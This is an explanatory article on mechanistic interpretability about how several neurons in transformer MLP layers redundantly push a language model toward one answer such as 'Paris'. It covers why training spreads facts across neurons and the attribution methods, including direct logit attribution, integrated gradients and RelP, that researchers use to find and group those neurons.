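# Redundant routes from neurons to one answer in language models

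## How several neurons can write to one output direction

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, traces such scores back to parts of the network, sometimes to single neurons. Redundancy makes this harder because several neurons may each raise the score of the same answer, such as "Paris". If a researcher switches one of them off, the model may still answer "Paris", and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the neuron did not contribute.

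Several neurons can write to the same output direction because a transformer, the network design behind current language models, adds together the outputs of its parts.

### The residual stream

For each token position in the text, a transformer keeps one long vector (a list of numbers), which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned code for the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention heads add information from other positions. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, contain the neurons and work on one position at a time. What a layer adds stays in the vector until a later layer cancels it.

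The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable. Strong overlap among the outputs of neurons related to Paris, however, comes from training rather than from the limited number of dimensions.

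### What one neuron adds

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the simplest design it has a read vector *k* and a write vector *v*, both fixed once training ends. The neuron takes the dot product of *k* with the stream *x*, which is large when the two point the same way. It passes the result through a nonlinear function *f*, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is a single number, the activation *a*, and the neuron adds its write vector to the stream, scaled by that number:

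*a* = *f*(*k* · *x*), output = *a* × *v*

The prompt affects a neuron's activation *a* but not its write vector *v*, so the neuron can only add multiples of *v* to the residual stream. The MLP layer's output is the sum of these scaled write vectors, plus a constant in some models.

Most recent models use "gated" neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes these as having two read vectors, one for a gate and one for a linear input. The gate's reading goes through a function that squashes negative values to nearly zero, and the result is multiplied by the linear reading to give the activation. Since the linear reading can have either sign, so can the activation, and the same neuron may add its write vector on one prompt and subtract it on another. Two gated neurons whose write vectors point in opposite directions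 can therefore still push the same answer up if their activations have opposite signs, so a search for neurons with similar effects can miss such pairs if it only compares write vectors.

### From a write vector to "Paris"

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and takes its dot product with one learned vector per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, from which the model computes probabilities. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a neuron's direct effect on a token's logit, before the final rescaling, as *a* × (*u* · *v*), where *a* is the neuron's activation, *u* is the token's vector and *v* is the neuron's write vector. A neuron with a positive activation therefore directly raises the logit for "Paris" whenever its write vector has a positive dot product with the vector for "Paris".

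That vector is an output direction, which is a direction in the stream that makes a given answer more likely. The term also covers directions that encode an attribute, such as "located in Paris", which later layers can turn into an answer.

A logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability where it was. Researchers therefore often work with a margin. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines it as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. If the alternative is "London", a neuron's direct contribution to the margin is

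*a* × *v* · (*u*(Paris) − *u*(London))

The model gives "Paris" and "London" the same probability when the margin is zero, and "Paris" is about four and a half times as likely as "London" when the margin is 1.5.

This is not exact, for two reasons. The first is that the rescaling depends on the whole stream, so a neuron's share of a logit depends slightly on what every other part has written. This is mostly harmless for the margin because the same scale applies to both tokens. Constant terms aside, it can change the size of the gap between them but not which one has the higher logit.

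The more serious limitation is that later layers process what an early neuron wrote, so the formula captures a neuron's whole effect only in the last MLP layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, raises this point against the common description of the stream as "linear". If the stream is changed halfway up, all the later MLPs, attention heads and rescaling steps respond nonlinearly, so the fact that layers add their outputs doesn't guarantee anything about how the final answer will change. The note acknowledges that additive interventions often work anyway, but argues that this should be shown by experiment each time, which seems reasonable.

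### Where the picture came from

This way of reading MLP layers comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). They called the read vectors keys and the write vectors values, and proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text while the matching value promotes the tokens likely to follow it. To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while keys in the higher layers responded to topics, such as television shows.

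Their finding that a layer's output blends the memories of many neurons matters most for redundancy. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In every layer examined, the top token for the layer as a whole was not the top token for any single neuron in at least about 68% of the examples.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits each neuron's effect on a token into a static score, which is the dot product of the neuron's write vector and the token vector, and a dynamic coefficient, which is the neuron's activation on the current prompt. Ranking the vocabulary by static score often gave readable lists. For one GPT-2 neuron, "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" ranked near the top. But annotators could tie only 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's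 write vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

The same study examined cases where an MLP layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place. The ten largest neuron outputs in such a GPT-2 layer gave that answer an average score of 1.3, but the scores ranged from −4.9 to 8.5. Some of a layer's strongest neurons therefore lower the answer's score even when the layer as a whole raises it.

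*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) applies the same account to the gated MLP layers of newer models (Llama-3, Qwen3 and Gemma-2), describing each layer's output as the sum of every neuron's activation times its write vector.

### Four landmark neurons

In an invented example, a model is given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and has to choose between "Paris" and "London". Four of its neurons have write vectors that favour "Paris". Neuron A fires on the Eiffel Tower, B on the Louvre, C on any Paris monument, and D on French culture in general. A and B have nearly the same write vector.

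| Part of the model | Static score, Paris minus London | Activation on this prompt | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Eiffel Tower) | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| B (Louvre) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C (Paris monuments) | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| D (French culture) | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

The rest of the model pushes the output towards "London", perhaps because "London" is more common in its training text. A, C and D outweigh that push, so the model answers "Paris" with a margin of 1.5. We assume for now that no later layer's output depends on any of the four neurons, so the sums are exact.

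Real neurons rarely represent just one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network keeps track of. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. One of its networks fits five features into two dimensions by arranging them as the corners of a pentagon. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, so activating one partly activates others. This packing is called superposition. In a language model, it would spread "Eiffel Tower" over many neurons, each of which also serves unrelated features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites the many neurons that respond to several kinds of input as a reason to doubt that networks divide naturally into neurons.

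More recent work is more favourable to neuron-level explanations. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons with a recognisable function. On 10.3% of fresh prompts, they found a group that accounted for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. On the rest they found none, either because no such group exists or because the search missed it.

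### Ablation and patching

To learn what a neuron contributes, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Ablation replaces the activation with an uninformative value, which can be zero, the neuron's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling). The result can depend on which replacement is used. When Yavuz set 12 neurons of the small model Qwen3-0.6B to zero on questions about capital cities, the margin fell by 27%, but giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that this also removed information about a particular city.

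Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations. During a run on the second prompt, the experimenter overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any shift must come from activations that depend on it. The comparison therefore excludes the parts of the model that handle English grammar or place names in general.

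### Convergent, redundant, additive and backup neurons

"These neurons all promote Paris" can describe several quite different situations.

A and B are convergent, meaning their write vectors point in similar directions. A researcher can check this from the weights alone. Convergence does not make B a backup for A. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, B is inactive and stays inactive if A is removed, because nothing in the prompt resembles the Louvre. Real models also have many neurons for one output property. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a large number of neurons tied to the language in which a model answers. They are spread across the layers, and none controlled the language by itself. The paper suggests that different neurons may handle different subcategories, such as words of one part of speech in one language.

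A, C and D are redundant on the Eiffel Tower prompt. All three are active and together supply 3.0, but anything above 1.5 is enough, so any two of them would do. Shilov and colleagues measured a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons in six different layers promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred token by an average of 0.42, compared with an average starting probability of 0.57. Removing six random neurons made almost no difference. Because the six neurons are in different layers, the later ones could in principle react when an earlier one is removed, and these figures alone don't show whether they do.

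Suppose the rest of the model pushes more strongly towards "London", at −2.5 instead of −1.5. A, C and D behave as before and their contributions still add up, but the margin falls to 0.5, so losing any one of them flips the answer. Whether a set of neurons is redundant on a particular prompt therefore depends on how much support the answer needs, and can't be determined by inspecting the neurons alone.

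Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that contributions from several parts of a model add up when it recalls a fact. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some parts of the model Pythia-2.8b promote words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", and other parts promote countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Both groups promote "Italy", so their contributions to it add up. Most of these parts could not do the task alone.

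A backup's activation changes after another component is removed. For example, a neuron E in a later layer might contribute nothing while A is intact but add 0.8 to the margin once A is removed, whereas C and D contribute the same amount before and after. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that behave like E. When an experimenter ablates a head that normally supplies a name, another head that had not been supplying it takes over. The general term for this response in later components is self-repair.

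Researchers disagree about whether backup components become active only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components were already active, opposing the component that the experimenter removes, and that their opposition weakens in proportion to that component's signal. On this account, E would contribute, say, −0.4 while A is active and nothing once A is removed. Removing A would then lower the margin by 0.8 instead of 1.2, and E would look like a backup that had become active in response.

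## Why training produces several neurons for one answer

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token in a large body of text. This procedure doesn't fix how many neurons should promote "Paris", and in principle a single neuron could respond to everything in Paris and promote the answer by itself. Researchers have proposed several reasons why trained models don't usually work this way. Some rest on proofs about simplified networks, some rest on measurements, and some are guesses. Some explain why many neurons write to one direction without explaining why the model could lose one of them and still give the same answer.

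### Many subjects, few answers

Different facts often have the same answer. Thousands of buildings, museums and streets share the answer "Paris", and thousands of athletes share a handful of sports. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) opened a series of Google DeepMind posts on how a language model recalls an athlete's sport. The third post contains a short argument against the idea of a single "basketball" neuron.

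A name such as "Michael Jordan" takes up two tokens. Early attention heads copy the first name to the surname's position, so the neurons there receive the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan". When a neuron takes the dot product of its read vector with this sum, it gets its reading for "Michael" plus its reading for "Jordan". If *f* is that total, before the neuron applies its nonlinear function, then

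*f*(Michael Jordan) + *f*(Tim Duncan) = *f*(Michael Duncan) + *f*(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four readings. Suppose the neuron fires when *f* is above some threshold, and that it fires on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who played basketball. The left side is then more than twice the threshold, so at least one of the names on the right must be above the threshold too. For example, if the readings are 2 for "Michael", 3 for "Jordan", 1 for "Tim" and 4 for "Duncan", and the threshold is 4.5, both players score 5 but "Michael Duncan" scores 6.

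This proof covers only a neuron with one read vector that reads the plain sum. A gated neuron has two read vectors and can handle these four names, because its gate can shut out Michael Duncan while its linear reading turns negative for Tim Jordan. That is unlikely to work for hundreds of players, since the number of wrong pairings grows much faster than the number of players. How often the wrong names appear in text also matters, because firing on a name that never appears does not increase the training loss.

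A model can get around the problem by splitting the lookup between neurons. For example, a neuron could add 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtract 1, and output zero if the result is negative. It would then fire only when both words are present. Many such neurons, each covering one or a few players, could write to the basketball direction, which would make them convergent.

Alternatively, earlier layers can mix the two words of a name nonlinearly, which the Google DeepMind team calls hashing. Each full name then gets its own vector, nearly at right angles to the others, even if the names share a word. A later neuron could read the sum of the basketball players' hashed vectors, so one neuron might be enough.

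The equation above holds exactly for any linear function, so it can also be used to test for mixing. When Google DeepMind applied this test to the outputs of the MLP layers that look up the sport, most layers were 60% to 70% of the way to completely destroying the linear structure, so the mixing is only partial. The name argument rules out one neuron that reads raw names, but it doesn't show how many neurons read the mixed ones.

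Larger models may also use several neurons for a job that one neuron does in a smaller model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to particular features in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. They also found that setting a single French-responding neuron to zero raised the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. That fits the idea that larger models spread French over more neurons, although it doesn't show what the other neurons do.

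### Storing more facts than there are neurons

A model that split the lookup as far as possible would have one neuron per fact. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares the efficiency of this scheme with that of distributed ones. It represents a fact as a pair of vectors, a key for the subject and a value for the answer. An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other.

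In the one-neuron scheme, each neuron's read vector is the key of its own fact, a threshold keeps the neuron inactive on every other key, and its write vector points along the answer's value. This works, but storing *F* facts takes *F* neurons. Each of a neuron's two vectors contains *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the residual stream, so the number of parameters grows as *d* × *F*.

In principle, a model could store the answers with far fewer parameters than one neuron per subject requires. There are *V* to the power *F* ways to assign one of *V* answers to each of *F* subjects, so specifying one assignment takes *F* × log₂*V* bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters only has to grow as *F* log *V*. For example, a table that assigns one of three sports to each of 1,500 athletes contains about 2,400 bits. In a model with a 2,560-dimensional residual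 stream, a neuron for every athlete would need 3.8 million parameters for the read vectors alone.

Dugan and colleagues reach the *F* log *V* rate with a design where no neuron is dedicated to a single fact. They give each answer a short code, whose length grows as log *V*, and assign a group of neurons to each number in the code. The neurons' gates are random, and the researchers solve a system of linear equations for the other read vectors so that each group's activations add up to the right number for every subject at once. A final linear step expands the code into a full-sized output. All the neurons in a group have the same write vector, so they are convergent by design, but their shared direction represents one part of a code rather than an answer such as "Paris". The proof covers many-to-one facts and requires that the answers' vectors don't cluster too tightly.

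Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a simpler design. The read vectors are random, and each neuron's write vector is a sum over all the facts, in which each answer's vector counts in proportion to the neuron's activation on that fact's key. Looking up one fact therefore brings in a little of every other fact. For *F* one-to-one facts with randomly oriented vectors, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

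1 − *C* × √(*F* log *F* / (*n* × *d*))

where *n* is the number of neurons and *C* is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact, and the rest is a limit on the interference from the others. Four times as many neurons cut that limit in half. The margin stays positive as long as *n* × *d*, which is proportional to the number of parameters, is large enough compared with *F* log *F*.

Trained networks seem to store facts in a distributed way too. In both studies, the researchers trained MLPs on random one-to-one facts and found that the number of parameters needed grew at the same rate as in the distributed designs. Dugan and colleagues' explicit design needed about 20 times as many parameters as the trained MLPs. Garcia and colleagues stored 2,048 facts in trained MLPs with no more than 256 neurons, which rules out a separate neuron for each fact. These networks were small and the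 facts were artificial, but earlier studies cited in both papers found that whole language models also store facts at close to the optimal rate. That is evidence against one neuron per fact, but it doesn't show how the models store facts instead.

Capacity explains why a model would spread facts over many neurons, but not why it could lose a neuron and still give the same answers. An MLP filled to capacity has some margins close to zero, so removing a neuron would probably change some answers.

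Garcia and colleagues offer a reason for spare margin, which is that a model needs it to handle inaccurate inputs. They put trained fact-storing MLPs into a one-layer transformer, where attention had to pick out the subject from among filler tokens. An MLP on its own gave the right answers as soon as every margin was above zero. The whole transformer became reliable only when the margins were clearly above zero, because attention delivered slightly inaccurate keys. One can infer from this result that spare margin should also help a model keep giving the right answer after it loses a neuron.

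### Averaging out noise

Superposition makes a single neuron's activation ambiguous, but several neurons together can be much clearer.

Gurnee and colleagues found an example of this in the Pythia models. They searched for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors until the researchers tested them on much more text. One neuron that fired on "prime factors", for example, also fired on many unrelated phrases.

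For "social security", the researchers show three neurons in one layer that mostly didn't respond to phrases containing just one of the two words. Each also fired on unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed.

Adding the neurons' activations works because the neurons have different false triggers. Suppose that each of three neurons has an activation of 1 on "social security" and up to 1.5 on its own false triggers. No threshold on a single neuron can separate "social security" from those triggers. But if no false trigger activates more than one neuron, the sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1.5 on anything else. A model can get this sum without an extra step if the three neurons have similar write vectors, because the residual stream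 adds their outputs. Gurnee and colleagues did the addition themselves, so their result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model combines it this way.

A group of neurons may also predict a feature better than any one of them because each neuron covers a different part of it. Neurons for different sports would together identify athletes, but only one would be active for each athlete, just as the Eiffel Tower and Louvre neurons in the landmark example are never active together. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing for this by checking which neurons are active at the same time. They note that this check doesn't always help, because neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would all be active for the same person but would each supply different information.

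In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that averaging can work on a large scale. Their network receives features that are each on or off, with only a few on at once, and must detect every pair of features that are on together. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require almost 500,000 neurons. In their design, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two are on. The network checks a pair by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both features. Other features interfere with some of these neurons but rarely with many of them at once, so the average is accurate.

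The number of neurons required grows more slowly than the number of features, let alone the number of pairs. In the simplest version, halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many neurons. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of neurons can extract this information from a wide enough network with random weights. The information may therefore already be spread across the neurons when training starts, and the network may only have to learn how to read it.

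These proofs concern very large networks and on/off features, so they don't predict how many neurons a real model would use for "Paris". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) covers detecting combinations of *k* features, which is closer to what recognizing names of three or more words would require.

Averaging is the explanation that leads most directly to redundancy. If *n* neurons contribute equally, removing one lowers the averaged signal by a fraction 1/*n*. The loss is a third with three neurons but only about 3% with 30, which would rarely change the answer.

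### The reward for a larger margin

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If there are only two candidates and the margin is *z*, this is

loss = ln(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, although by less and less, and never reaches zero. In the landmark example, the margin of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. Without neuron D (French culture), the margin would be 0.7 and the loss would double to 0.40. Training therefore favours keeping D, even though the model would still answer "Paris" without it.

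This arithmetic doesn't explain why the margin should come from several neurons, since making neuron A's write vector longer would reduce the loss just as well. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that combining several simple mechanisms is easier for models than building one precise mechanism with more steps. They cite earlier work on toy models as support but don't explain why it would be easier.

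They add that imprecise mechanisms do little harm because of softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them. In the Colosseum example, suppose one group of parts adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", the other adds 3 to "Italy" and "Spain", and these are the only possible answers. Either group alone gives "Italy" a probability of just under one half, tied with a wrong answer. Together they give "Italy" a logit of 6 and the other two answers 3 each, which raises the probability of "Italy" to 91%.

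Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and have a fixed bias of 1.5 towards "false".

| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Bias | Margin for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
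| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The two contributions are additive but not redundant, because the model gets 6 wrong if it loses either one. Suppose training adds a third component, which has memorised some multiples of 6, including 6 itself, and adds 1 to the margin for each of them. For 6, the margin rises to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.20, while nothing changes for 4, 9 or 5. The model can now lose any one of the three components and still get 6 right. It has become redundant on 6 without any self-repair, because adding more evidence reduced the loss.

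## Finding and grouping the neurons that write to an answer

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons. To find the ones that push it towards answering "Paris", a researcher has to choose an output direction and a token position, score the neurons there, and decide which of them belong together. Each choice changes which neurons the researcher finds, and some neurons that affect the answer are hard to find.

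### Choosing a direction

The obvious direction is the answer's token vector, or unembedding vector, *u*(Paris), but it can also pick out neurons that raise the logit for "Paris" for reasons unrelated to the city. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports "token frequency neurons" in Pythia-410M, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs. A neuron that promotes all common words may therefore be mistaken for one specific to Paris.

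Subtracting an alternative, as in *u*(Paris) − *u*(London), removes most of what the two answers have in common. It also removes neurons that promote cities in general, which the model needs to answer with a city at all. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shows how the model picks the right name, but not how it predicts a name at all.

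The third option is a probe, a linear classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. Google DeepMind tried two ways of making one in its study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls athletes' sports, and the quicker way was to train it on examples. But a trained probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researcher still has to change the activations along the probe's directions and check that the output changes.

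The other way is to derive the probe from the model's own weights. One attention head in layer 16 did much of the work of carrying the sport from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. Combining this head's weights with the unembedding vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gave a probe that needed no training. The researchers used it to replace everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, and it still named the right sport for 98% of the athletes. (The full model scores 100%, because they had kept only athletes it got right.)

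### Choosing a token position

The model computes the next token's logits from the residual stream at the final position, which is "of" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". A neuron that fires at "Tower" can affect the answer only if an attention head carries its output forward. The landmark example so far leaves out this attention step, and every neuron in it contributes directly.

In real models, much of the lookup seems to happen at the subject's last token. A probe that Google DeepMind derived from the model's weights could read an athlete's sport at the last token of the name with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. It did nearly as well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't mention sport. Replacing the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little harm, so most of the lookup happens in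 the MLP layers at that position.

A search at the final token finds different neurons. Chughtai and colleagues report that MLP layers there promote many members of the requested category, such as many countries when the prompt asks for a country. A researcher who searches only at the final token, "of", might therefore find neurons for cities and miss the ones for the Eiffel Tower.

### Scoring direct contributions

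With a direction *d* in hand, the cheapest search uses only the weights. It ranks neurons by the cosine between *d* and each write vector *v*:

cos(*v*, *d*) = (*v* · *d*) / (|*v*| × |*d*|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ranking neurons by the absolute value of the cosine makes sense in models with gated neurons, because a negative activation reverses what the neuron writes.

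This search finds convergent neurons, active or not. Direct logit attribution also takes the activation *a* into account. It gives the same contributions as the landmark table, but with the final rescaling included:

direct contribution = *a* × (*v* · *d*) / *s*

Here *s* is the number that normalisation, the rescaling step, divides the residual stream by. In the landmark example, ranking the neurons by weights alone puts C first, A and B tied for second, and D last. When the ranking also includes activations, the order is A, C, D, and B drops to zero because it is inactive.

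For a neuron at the subject's position, the formula has to include the head that carries its output. A head gives each earlier position an attention weight *α*, and it multiplies what it reads there by a fixed matrix *W*, which researchers call its OV matrix. The neuron's contribution through that head is

*a* × *α* × (*d* · *Wv*) / (*s* × *s*′)

where *s*′ is the normalisation divisor at the head's input. Suppose neuron A fires at "Tower" with an activation of 4.0, the head gives "Tower" an attention weight of 0.5, *d* · *Wv* is 0.6 and both divisors are 1. A then adds 1.2 to the margin, the same as before.

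Since *d* · *Wv* equals (*W*ᵀ*d*) · *v*, the researcher can compute *W*ᵀ*d* once and search for neurons at "Tower" that write in that direction. The weight-derived sports probe works the same way.

The formula covers only one head, but a neuron's output usually reaches the end through several heads. In the athlete study, the second to sixth most important heads got a large part of their effect by reading what the layer-16 head had written at the name. Chughtai and colleagues also warn that tracing a head's output back to source tokens may mislead in long prompts, because models move information and store it on intermediate tokens.

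### Adding effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution leaves out a neuron's effects through later neurons. A researcher could measure these by ablating each neuron and rerunning the model, but this takes far too long with 459,000 neurons at every token position. Gradients are a faster substitute. A gradient is the rate at which the margin changes with a neuron's activation, and one backward pass yields the gradients for all neurons. Attribution patching multiplies each gradient by a chosen change in activation, such as the change from one prompt to another.

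This works badly when a later unit has saturated. Suppose a later unit outputs its input *x* up to a maximum of 1, and neuron A alone raises *x* from 0 to 3. At 3, a small change in A doesn't change the unit's output, so the gradient and A's score are both zero. But removing A would lower the unit's output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline activation *a*′ to the actual one:

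score = (*a* − *a*′) × average of ∂*m*/∂*a* along the path

where *m* is the quantity of interest, such as the margin. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct score of 1.

If only one neuron moves along the path, this score equals the effect of patching that neuron, by basic calculus. In practice, researchers take perhaps ten steps and move many neurons together, so the scores divide up a joint effect, and a neuron's score may not equal the effect of patching it alone.

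*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass. RelP, short for relevance patching, replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input on this prompt. The saturated unit turned 3 into 1, so RelP would treat it as multiplying by 1/3 and would also give A a score of 1. This score matches the effect of removing A, but the two can differ when several neurons feed the same unit. RelP also holds attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at their values on this prompt.

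Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two readings of the stream. If the readings are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but summing each reading times its gradient gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the gradient at each of these products, which brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, a contribution would double each time it passed through a gated layer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts resembling the John and Mary sentence. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the scores from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. The scores are for whole MLP outputs, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for a single neuron.

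The advantage may also depend on the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares methods on five benchmark tasks in Llama 3.1, scoring whole attention heads and MLP layers. RelP and the best method based on ordinary gradients both have an average error of 0.08.

### How many neurons an agreement task needs

The main experiments in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* concern single neurons. They test whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, for example by preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, the researchers scored units of the model on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects. They kept the highest-scoring units as a "circuit", the part of the model that supposedly does the task, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

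The test measures a circuit's faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the margin that remains when every unit outside the circuit takes its average value, and it should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the units inside the circuit take their average values instead, and, despite the name, it should be close to 0. Completeness matters more for redundancy because a circuit might be perfectly faithful even if neurons outside it could do the same job. In that case, removing the circuit would leave much of the margin in place.

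The researchers compared several kinds of unit:

- Neuron activations.
- The coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the layer has added up all the scaled write vectors.
- Features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

Earlier comparisons treated output coordinates as neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are. With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, they were as small as the feature circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The difference between neuron activations and output coordinates was similar in two Gemma 2 models, at about a hundredfold.

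The paper hypothesizes that training favors aligning useful properties with individual neurons, rather than with individual output coordinates, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Two hundred neurons is a small part of the model, but it is a large number for a choice between two verb forms. In the template with "near the cars", the five highest-scoring neurons at the last noun scored 0.52, 0.36, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25, and dozens more had smaller scores. Nearly all the scores were positive, so these neurons mostly pushed toward the same verb form at the same position. They are therefore good candidates for redundancy, although the scores don't measure how many of them could be removed without changing the answer.

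The connections between neurons were much less sparse. To get above 80% faithfulness, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper also studies a task closer to the landmark example. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP to score each neuron's effect on the sum of the five highest logits, and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum.

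For the Dallas question this gave 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written earlier from examples of text that activates each neuron. They sorted the 23 into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some members respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | "capital" in English, "capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
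| State | 6 | 0–21 | "state" in English, "state" in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0–5 | Houston, places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6–21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | words ending in "un" |

These groups match those that Anthropic researchers found in a different model with a different kind of unit. The match is less striking because the 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit and were chosen for their descriptions.

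The steering results are better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, and for every group except "State" they found a value that changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Multiplying by −4 reverses the neurons' effect and makes it four times as strong, which is a much larger change than removing the group. The results therefore show what the groups can do, which may be more than they normally contribute.

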